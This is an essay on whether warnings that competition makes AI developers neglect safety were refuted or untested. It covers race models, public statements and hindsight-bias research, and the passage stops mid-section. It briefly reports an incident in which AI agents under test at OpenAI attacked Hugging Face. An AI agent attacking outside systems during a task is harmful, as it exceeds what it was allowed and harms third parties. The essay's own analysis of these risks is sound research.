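# Were Fears About AI Race Incentives Wrong or Merely Untested?

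## What was the fear, and what would make it wrong rather than untested?

For more than a decade, researchers, campaigners and some AI companies have warned that competition among AI developers will lead them to neglect safety. The warning is mostly about the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though it extends to rival states. It is hard to tell whether events have since shown the warning to be mistaken, because a few years without a disaster could mean either that the danger was never there or that nothing has yet tested the warning.

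The fear starts from the incentive to cut testing short. A developer that skips a month of testing reaches the market a month sooner, and it alone gains the customers and investors that come with an early lead. If the system then does serious damage, most of that damage falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes this as an ordinary market failure, in which the cost of developing a product does not include all of the product's costs to society.

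Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that five developers compete, and that a developer gains $10 million by being a month ahead of the rest and loses $10 million by being a month behind. Each skipped month of testing adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing $50 billion, of which $1 billion falls on each developer and $45 billion on everyone else. A developer deciding alone skips the month, because the $10 million gain exceeds its expected loss of $1 million (a thousandth of $1 billion). The other four reason the same way. Once all five have skipped, nobody is ahead, so nobody gains the $10 million. Each developer now carries an expected loss of $5 million from five separate risks, and the public carries $225 million. Economists call this a collective action problem, because all five would have done better if they had all kept testing, but none had reason to do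 so alone.

*AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay in Time, compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint, reasoning that Bob might go anyway and would be less careful. The essay argues against racing, because the sprinter drowns too. The figures above support this objection, since a developer whose own share of the damage exceeded $10 billion would expect to lose by skipping the month if it believed the one-in-a-thousand estimate. So the fear depends on developers escaping most of the harm or underestimating it.

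Even a developer with no rivals would neglect safety to some degree, because it too would escape most of the cost of harm to strangers. The fear is that competition adds a *race incentive*, a reward for being first or keeping up that makes a developer spend less on safety, or release sooner, than it would without rivals.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, set out an early version of the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They assumed at least a moderate advantage to moving first, several companies competing to stay ahead, and no entrenched leader. They granted that the first assumption might be false, because late entrants can borrow the leader's research and learn from the market's reaction, and they described their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios rather than a set of predictions. They also asked why drug companies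 do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a great deal from reaching the market early. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability law and customers already make those companies bear much of the cost of a failure. They expected all three to be weaker in AI because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, little regulation aimed at AI existed, and many of the harms fall on people who never bought anything. They therefore feared competition under particular laws and market conditions, and better laws could remove the danger.

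### Three public statements

OpenAI said in its Charter that it was concerned about the late stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The Charter, a statement of principles, first appeared in April 2018 (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). It defined AGI as systems that act largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The promise addresses the concern because it would remove a competitor from the race. OpenAI's newer list, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), makes no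 such promise, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Rivalry may explain why OpenAI left it out, but the omission alone isn't enough to show that.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. The letter asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. It was about a race already under way, whereas the Charter looked ahead to a late stage of development.

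Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, gave the most concrete account of the three. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that companies working towards advanced AI were under enormous pressure to move fast, beat competitors to market and raise money. In some companies, she said, the launch date determined how much safety work staff could fit in beforehand, when a clear safety standard should have determined the launch date. These claims are about company behaviour, so an outsider with access could check them even if no catastrophe occurred.

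### Three claims inside one fear

People who voice the fear, and people who dismiss it, often treat it as a single proposition. It contains at least three.

- The *conduct claim*: competition changes what developers do, so that they test less, release sooner or accept more risk than they otherwise would.
- The *accident claim*: that change in conduct makes accidents more likely.
- The *catastrophe claim*: an accident, when it comes, will be catastrophic.

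Any one of these claims can fail while the others hold. The conduct claim fails if customers, courts or regulators punish carelessness hard enough that rivals compete on reliability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges in its section on competition that liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can all change the outcome, and that any effect on testing or release dates has to be shown in the particular setting. The accident claim fails if the tests that developers drop were catching nothing, or if early release to a small group of users exposes faults that months in the laboratory would have missed. The catastrophe claim fails if accidents turn out to be frequent and embarrassing but small.

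Combining the claims makes it easy to draw too much from a single piece of evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, wrote that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks of AI more acute, which joins the conduct claim to the accident claim in one sentence. Karpf (2026) emphatically agreed with that sentence in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an article otherwise hostile to Amodei. Their agreement is interesting, but both are offering opinions about conduct rather than measurements of it.

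The same problem arises with an actual accident, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach prompted much of that autumn's argument. Advisor Perspectives' *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2026) presented it as a sign of what happens when speed comes first and safety second. But an accident can happen to a developer with no rivals. The breach would support the conduct claim only with evidence that OpenAI tested or contained its agents less carefully because others were close behind. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that a more capable group of agents that behaved equally badly could have caused a catastrophe. He may well be right, but this is a forecast about later systems, and what happened that summer cannot confirm it.

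Someone can be confident in the conduct claim and still think a catastrophe is unlikely. They might give the conduct claim a 90% chance of being true, the accident claim 80% if the conduct claim is true, and the catastrophe claim 5% if both are. The chance that all three are true is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 3.6%. Since this person already expects no catastrophe, the fact that none has occurred gives them almost no reason to change the 90%.

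### Terms for judging a warning

Most of these warnings are *conditional predictions* of the form "if C holds, then E will follow with probability p", or P(E | C) = p. An example is "if it freezes tonight, there is a 10% chance that the pipe in the shed will burst", which gives no probability of a burst on a mild night.

The *condition* is the "if" part, which here is the frost. In the AI warnings, it usually includes close rivals, a large prize for being first, and models capable of serious harm.

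A *quiet interval* is a period in which the feared harm has not occurred, such as the three weeks since the householder started worrying about the pipe. How reassuring those weeks should be depends on the hazard and the exposure. The *hazard* is the probability that the harm occurs in the next unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. For a pipe that is still intact this evening, it is the chance of a burst tonight. *Exposure* is how much opportunity for the harm a period contained. Five nights of hard frost strain the pipe more than fifty mild ones, so they contain more exposure. With AI, exposure depends on which systems developers built and how people used them, as well as on how many months passed.

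Finally, a *leading indicator* is something observable that the feared mechanism should change well before any disaster. Time spent on testing before a release is an obvious candidate for AI, and Toner's remark about launch dates is roughly that kind of report.

Arguments about the pause letter depend a good deal on exposure. Amodei now says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. If he is right, that counts against the letter's timing, but it also makes the absence of disaster in 2023 poor evidence that racing is harmless, since the systems available offered little opportunity for the harm in question.

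### Five verdicts

Suppose an engineer inspects an old bridge and warns that if lorries over 40 tonnes use it daily, there is a 70% chance that a girder will give way within five years. We could later reach any of five verdicts on the warning.

| Verdict | When it applies | The bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The condition held for long enough, and the harm that the forecast made likely did not come | Heavy lorries cross daily for five years and the girders stay sound |
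| Untested | The condition did not hold, or the time is not up | The quarry that would have sent the lorries never opens, or only six months have passed |
| Averted | People acted on the warning, and their action prevented the harm | The council reads the report and strengthens the girders |
| Borne out | The condition held and the harm came by the route the forecaster described | Heavy lorries cross daily and a girder gives way under the load |
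| Too vague to judge | The warning fixes no condition, harm or period that anyone could check | The engineer said only that heavy traffic would mean trouble sooner or later |

Evidence can refute a warning to different degrees. The engineer gave the bridge a 30% chance of surviving, so finding it sound after five years counts against the warning but doesn't disprove it. If the engineer had given the same warning about ten separate bridges and all ten had stood, we could reject the warning, because the engineer's own figures would put the chance of that at 0.3^10, or about six in a million.

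People who call a fear "averted" sometimes offer too little evidence. They need a record that the council acted because of the report, and some reason to think that the girders would have failed otherwise. If the bridge stands because the quarry went bankrupt, the fear is "untested". A fear is "borne out" only if the bridge fails in the way the report predicted, so a collapse caused by a barge hitting a pier doesn't count.

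People often say that a warning was "wrong" without choosing among these. In *Our principles*, Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of GPT-2, an early language model, and in retrospect calls this "a misplaced worry". OpenAI released the weights in 2019, so a forecast that GPT-2 would do grave damage would count as refuted. But Altman says the company was nervous because it was not sure what the effects would be, and a good outcome cannot refute a statement of uncertainty.

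Each of the three claims needs its own verdict. Evidence against the conduct claim would be developers with close rivals and a large prize giving safety as much time and money as they would without those pressures. Nobody can observe the same company without its rivals, so the comparison has to be indirect, such as between a company's testing before and after a competitor caught up. The accident claim would look wrong if companies that cut their testing had no more accidents, for the same exposure, than companies that did not. The catastrophe claim is the slowest to test, because only accidents involving systems capable of serious harm bear on it directly. A long series of such accidents, all contained, would be strong evidence against it. A period with no accidents would not be evidence either way.

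The public statements differ in the same way. Toner's account of launch dates could be checked on the day she gave it. The Charter's concern was about a late stage of AGI development, so anyone who thinks that stage has not arrived has to call the concern untested. The pause letter's description of the labs in 2023 could be checked, but its warning about losing control of civilisation had no date or probability.

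By early 2026 some commentators held that the fear had proved wrong. The White House adviser David Sacks had expressed a similar view in an August 2025 post that began "The Doomer narratives were wrong", which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted. But Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he also said the race could change. By autumn 2026 others held that events had proved the fear right, and Platformer wrote that several of the scenarios safety researchers had described three years earlier "have become nonfiction".

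## What do models of an AI race predict, and under what conditions?

Economists and other theorists model competition over safety as a game. They give each player a few choices and a payoff for every outcome, and look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. The five developers who all skipped a month of testing had reached one. Writing a warning as a game makes it easier to judge later, because the theorist has to specify the conditions under which it applies. Nearly all of these games are about the conduct claim. Theorists take the accident claim for granted in them, by assuming that a developer who takes fewer precautions or moves faster is more likely to cause a disaster.

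### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work extends or disputes the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI, which will be very powerful. Each team has a capability, c, that it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's s affects the risk of disaster, because the other teams never finish. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

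A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI itself and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. Enmity runs from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. Team A has 0.9, team B has 0.5, and both have an enmity of 0.5, meaning each values the other's safe win half as much as its own. If both chose total safety (1), A would win by 0.4 without a disaster, and B would get 0.5. But B could cut its safety to just below 0.6, overtake A, and get almost 0.6. A therefore has to cut its own safety until B no longer gains by overtaking. B must be just over 0.4 less safe than A to overtake, so it would get about A's safety minus 0.4 by overtaking and half of A's safety by letting A win. These are equal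 when A's safety is 0.8, so A stops there and wins, with a 20% chance of disaster.

In general, the same steps show that A's safety equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises to 1, A's safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity stays at 0.5 but B's capability rises to 0.8, close to A's, the chance of disaster is 80%. With the original gap and an enmity of 0.4 or less, A could be completely safe.

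Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Capabilities range evenly from 0 to a maximum, μ, and there are n teams, all with safety level s and enmity e. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which it already had a 1/n chance of doing, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose total safety. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with μ because capability then matters more to winning, relative to cutting safety.

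In a third case, each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. Safety is then c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. When μ is 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
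| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that doesn't know its position gains little on average from cutting corners on safety, but it has a strong incentive to do so if it learns that a rival is close behind.

More information or more teams can sometimes make disaster less likely. With μ at 1, two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if both teams know both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. If μ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. This is because only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

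Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so 67% is not a forecast. The model shows only whether the risk rises or falls when enmity, the number of teams or the gap between them changes.

### Luck, secrecy and the chance to respond

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, however narrow the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck into a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

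e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where this e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and over 99% when m is 50.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly improves the odds of winning. Whether openness helps also depends on how decisive the race is. States that can see each other's capability may discover a wide gap and compete less hard, or discover that they are evenly matched and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger from evenly matched rivals outweighs the benefit only when the race is highly decisive, which in their main illustration means a decisiveness parameter, m, above about 6. At lower values, full knowledge is safer than each state knowing only its own capability. If the loser's carelessness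 also contributes to the risk, as it would if both sides ran dangerous tests during the race, both take fewer precautions because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

Their historical cases include the American missile programme of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had 4. A mistaken belief about a rival can evidently produce haste. But this was a weapons build-up, and it is stronger evidence about speed than about neglected precautions.

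Secrecy looks worse in models where rivals can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. If each firm can see what the other has built, a firm that abandons restraint soon faces a rival doing the same. If new capabilities stay hidden until they are deployed, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses only once, so rivals cannot respond. AI companies release new systems repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic on this point.

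### When carelessness spreads

Developers may also copy whatever seems to work for others. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to imitate those with higher payoffs. Each developer is either safe or unsafe. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one and spends nothing on precautions, but it has a probability p of a setback in which it loses all its winnings.

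When the final prize is large and close, safe conduct can be better for developers as a group and still fail to spread. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives s times sooner, but each developer keeps it with probability only 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if (1 − p) × s is less than 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. Safe conduct needs a higher risk to spread, because unsafe developers gain at the expense of safe ones. Before allowing for speed and setbacks, an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, a total of one and a half prizes. A safe developer wins half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. The unsafe total is three times the safe total, so safe conduct spreads if 3 × (1 − p) × s is less than 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

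If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose to be safe without anyone making them. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development takes over even though developers would all do better if they were all safe. Below 33%, unsafe development also takes over, but it gives developers a higher average payoff than safety would. Because that average counts only the developers' own payoffs, the result would not justify unsafe development that mainly hurts other people.

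The results change when the prize is far away and developers depend on what they earn in each round. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each, given a market worth 4, precautions costing 1 and the same speed advantage. A 60% chance of losing everything cuts the unsafe developers' expected earnings to 0.8 each. At that level of risk, Han and colleagues found that unsafe developers dominated a short race and safe developers dominated a long one, partly because unsafe developers had a 10% chance of being caught each round. In this model, then, believing that the decisive breakthrough is near should itself make developers less careful.

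There is a little experimental evidence on whether people behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up volunteers who chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps in each round. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference.

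In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The imitation fits the theory, but every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competing. Volunteers playing for small stakes may also behave differently from a company's board.

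Theorists disagree about whether a player who falls behind will turn reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### More firms, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total, they shift resources from safety to speed because each has more rivals to outrun. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI too, but when there are few firms it can lower the risk of catastrophe, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety.

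Once the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to Dziuda's article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In an invented example, a firm that stays out faces a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 100, so its expected loss is 20. If it joins, the chance rises to 22%, but the firm also gains 5 on average from its chance of winning, so its expected loss is 17. It therefore joins, although it would be better off if nobody were racing. This might explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on it, since a rule that binds everyone would remove the reason to join.

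*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however large, need not stop developers from racing, although many people expect it would. A catastrophe that everyone shares cancels out of each competitor's decision. In the example above, this would be true if the chance of catastrophe were 20% whether or not the firm joined. The firm would then expect to lose the same amount either way, so any prize would be reason enough to join. If joining raises the chance to 22%, the size of the catastrophe does matter. With a catastrophe that cost the firm 1,000, its expected net loss would be 200 if it stayed out and 215 if it joined, so it would stay out.

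Fudenberg and Koh found that the risk of disaster can deter firms from racing. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. The leader can therefore reduce its own risk by pausing. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader holds back until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. So a period of restraint would not prove that there was no incentive to race, because the same two firms with the same payoffs could have raced.

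The disagreement is about whether a developer thinks its own restraint would make it noticeably safer. A clear leader may well think so, but one of ten firms at a similar level probably won't.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of labs' hurry comes from wanting to win and how much from ignoring the risk that their own disaster would also destroy their rivals' business. In the main scenario, three racing labs have a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 4% if a common rule set their pace. Removing only the contest for the prize would close more than 90% of that gap. However, the share attributed to the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first, and averaging the two orders gives 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share is 44%.

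These shares cannot show that AI companies respond to a race incentive, because Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research and then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The paper does make some predictions that events could contradict. A lab that slows down alone should achieve much less than a rule binding every lab, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. The White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed, should not slow anyone down.

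### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Competition can affect when a firm releases a system as well as how much safety work it does. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now, or test it first and release it later. A firm earns 1 for each period in which it has the market to itself with a safe system, and pays liability if it releases an unsafe one.

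Suppose that each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, that an unsafe release costs 5, and that testing always catches the fault. Releasing now has an expected value of 0.8 − 1, or −0.2, in the first period, so two firms acting together would wait. But a firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival joins later. With a moderate correlation between the two systems' faults (0.5) and equal weight on both periods, the model gives three different outcomes:

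- If the first firm would keep 60% of the market, both firms wait.
- If it would keep 70%, what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. Each earns 0.44 if both wait and 0.34 if both release. But a firm that waits while its rival releases earns only about 0.30, so a firm that expects its rival to move will move too.
- If it would keep 80%, each firm releases early whatever it expects.

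Choi and colleagues describe the outcome in which both release at 70% as a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. A change in expectations is enough to produce it, even if the technology and the market stay the same.

They also found conditions under which competition has the opposite effect. Suppose testing misses many faults, and the two systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. Each firm can then learn whether its system is safe by watching what happens when its rival releases first. The firms would jointly profit from an early release, but each would rather the other took the risk, so one or both hold back. This reduces their profits, but the public may be better off if the possible harm is large.

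The waiting result assumes that a firm can withdraw a faulty system before it does further damage. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but if the first failure could be irreversible, firms could learn nothing useful from it. Still, a firm that delays a launch may be waiting for a rival to try first, so a delay alone is weak evidence that competition hasn't made the firm less cautious.

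### Is there really a race?

All of these models include some reward for being ahead, and critics have disputed its size. In the 2013 model, if two teams are level, the smallest cut in safety makes the team that cuts certain to win, so a cut is nearly always worthwhile. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post, calls this a cliff. In reality, being slightly faster only improves a team's odds, and the team also suffers if its AI goes wrong.

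The post replaces the cliff with a test. A developer should move resources from safety to speed only if

(proportional fall in its chance of building a safe AI) ÷ (proportional rise in its chance of winning)

is less than the share of the expected value that it would lose if its rival won instead. Say that a cut raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a rise of a tenth, and lowers its chance of building a safe AI from 80% to 76%, a fall of a twentieth. The ratio is 0.5. If the rival is equally safe and the developer values the rival's success at 70% of its own, it would lose a share of 0.3 and should not make the cut. If it values the rival's success at only 20% of its own, it would lose 0.8 and should.

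This is a good objection to the cliff, but the same arithmetic still allows a race between hostile rivals. Even an unselfish developer can have reason to speed up. In one of the post's examples, as readers corrected it in the comments, a developer that cares only that someone builds a safe AI faces a reckless rival, and it should still move towards speed if its current chance of winning is below a quarter. Another commenter argued that the real pressure comes from hundreds of small rounds, because a company that shows slightly stronger results each time attracts the money to hire more researchers. Such a company has a reason to hurry even if nobody ever wins outright.

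Katja Grace, who wrote the Time essay about the crowd on thin ice, makes the more basic objection that developers may be racing by mistake, even though the payoffs give them no incentive to race. In terms of the 2018 test, racing would then reduce safety by such a large proportion that no rational developer would accept it.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) question whether there is a prize to win, mainly in the competition between the United States and China. They argue that AI has no finish line and that a lead doesn't last, because rivals copy what works. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Users also switch easily between models. Gan's compatible theoretical result is that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none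 could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set.

But four months may be long enough to matter. Investors and customers can reward a lead even when everyone knows it is temporary, and Choi and colleagues give reasons early customers might stay, such as an assistant having learned their habits. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a lead could last if AI systems began to improve themselves at an accelerating rate, though they doubt this will happen.

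They also think that believing in a race can create one, because each side sees the other hurrying and concludes that it must hurry too, and they expect safety to suffer. If they are right, the conduct claim could be true even if no large prize exists. A forecaster who had made "a large prize for being first" the condition would then have to say that it was unmet, even though developers had cut their testing. Developers' belief in the prize would be a better condition, and it is easier to observe.

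### Directions without dates

None of the models predicts when anything will happen. Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include time, and Han and colleagues' model counts rounds of unknown length. Gan gives durations of 18 months for racing labs and 69 months for labs under a common rule. But the 18 months is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the count starts at an unspecified date when AI can automate machine learning engineering.

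Any year attached to the fear therefore comes from outside the models, usually from a forecast of how fast AI will improve. If that year passes without a disaster, the forecast may have been wrong while the account of incentives was right. The models do support comparisons that outsiders could make long before a disaster. The leading indicators below are inferences from each mechanism. None is conclusive alone, since a company might shorten its testing because its tests had become more efficient.

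| Condition | Predicted effect | Source of the prediction | Leading indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals know that they are nearly level, and a small lead usually wins | The leader takes fewer precautions | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | Time spent on testing falls when a rival catches up |
| The first to release keeps most of the customers | Firms release before they finish testing | Choi and colleagues | Launch dates move forward when a rival is about to launch |
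| More firms divide the same pool of resources | A larger share goes to speed | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Safety's share of staff and computing falls as new firms enter |
| The prize seems close, and carelessness carries a moderate risk | Unsafe conduct spreads by imitation | Han and colleagues | One firm drops a precaution and others soon drop it too |
| The danger is high, and the leader can reduce it by pausing | The leader holds back | Fudenberg and Koh | The leader slows development, then resumes when a rival or safety research catches up |
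| Firms hide new capabilities until release | Mutual restraint is harder to sustain | Fudenberg and Koh | Commitments to slow down fail more often where firms keep stronger models private for longer |
| Tests are weak, and rivals' systems share the same faults | Firms wait for someone else to go first | Choi and colleagues | Firms launch soon after a similar system has proved safe in use |
| Discoveries reach every developer at once | Developers slow down | Gan | The share of computing spent on research falls as copying gets faster |

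## How does knowing what happened distort the judgment of an earlier warning?

Theories of racing give little indication of when harm would occur, so most people judge the fear by what has happened since. Psychologists have found two common errors in such judgments. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to overestimate how predictable it was. *Outcome bias* is judging a decision or forecast by how things turned out rather than by what people knew at the time. Someone who says, after three years without an accident, that there was obviously never going to be one may be showing hindsight bias, and if they add that the people who worried were fools, they may be showing outcome bias too.

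### The war with the Gurkhas

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes an experiment about the campaign that British forces in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in November 1814. Fischhoff chose this war because students could reason about it without already knowing how it ended. Each student read a passage of about 150 words, which explained that the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought bravely on ground that suited them, and that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. One group read nothing more. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the result of the war, which was different for each group. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four results had been, given the passage.

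| Result | Estimate by students who read no result | Estimate by students who read that this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The figures in the last column add up to 170%. Everyone had read the same passage, so the figures can't all be correct estimates of what it made likely.

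Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. Over all the versions he made 24 comparisons, and in every one of them students gave a result a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. (Doubling the odds turns a 25% chance into a 40% chance.)

The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a scale from 1 to 7. In one group, those who believed that the British had won rated the officers' hard-won caution at 5.8. Those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1, close to the 4.3 from students who had read no result. People could easily judge AI companies in a similar way, deciding after a quiet period that fear of lawsuits had mattered most all along, or after an accident that the pressure of launch dates had.

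Fischhoff then tested whether people notice this influence. He gave 80 more students a result to read and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported result were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere, and those who had read a result guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8. The students either didn't notice the effect or couldn't undo it, and they credited other people with more foresight than those people had.

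### What people remember having predicted

These students were estimating what they would have thought, but Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, compared people's memories with forecasts they had actually made. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible events on each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to several months after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their figures, and then asked which events they thought had happened.

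About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is not clearly different from chance.

This weaker result is the one that applies to a quiet interval, and it depends on how worried people had been. According to the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data, someone who had given 60% to an event that did not happen typically remembered saying about 45%, while someone who had given 5% remembered about 10%. Low figures have little room to fall, and ordinary forgetting tends to push them up. So three quiet years might lead a person who once thought disaster likely to remember being calmer. These data give no reason to expect that of someone who put the chance at 5%.

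Memory shifted much further when people believed the event had happened. On the same fitted lines, someone who had given such an event a 20% chance typically remembered giving it about 61%. If that carries over to AI, people who say after an accident that they had always expected it deserve more suspicion than people who say after a quiet period that they had never worried.

Among students who recalled their forecasts within about two weeks of the trip, 67% showed the bias for events that had happened, compared with 84% in the groups with longer delays. For events that had not happened, the share fell from 64% to 51%. The CIA (1999) describes the same study and says the bias grew with time for both kinds of event, but Fischhoff and Beyth's figures don't support that for events that had not happened. The researchers suggested that people may be less impressed by news that something did not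 happen, or may not notice it at all.

Research on terrorism gives an example of the stronger effect outside the classroom. In *Hindsight-Choice Bias in Combating Terrorism*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2004) asked people how their estimates of the risk had changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. More than half said their estimates had not risen. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that they should have risen, because a major attack had seemed improbable and its probability was very uncertain. Unlike Fischhoff and Beyth in their study of Nixon's trips, they did not have people's estimates from before the event. Some respondents may therefore have been just as worried before the attacks, though it seems unlikely that more than half were.

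### Three kinds of hindsight

In a review of the research, Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divided the bias into three components. They gave each a phrase for the case in which something happens, and each has a counterpart for a quiet interval:

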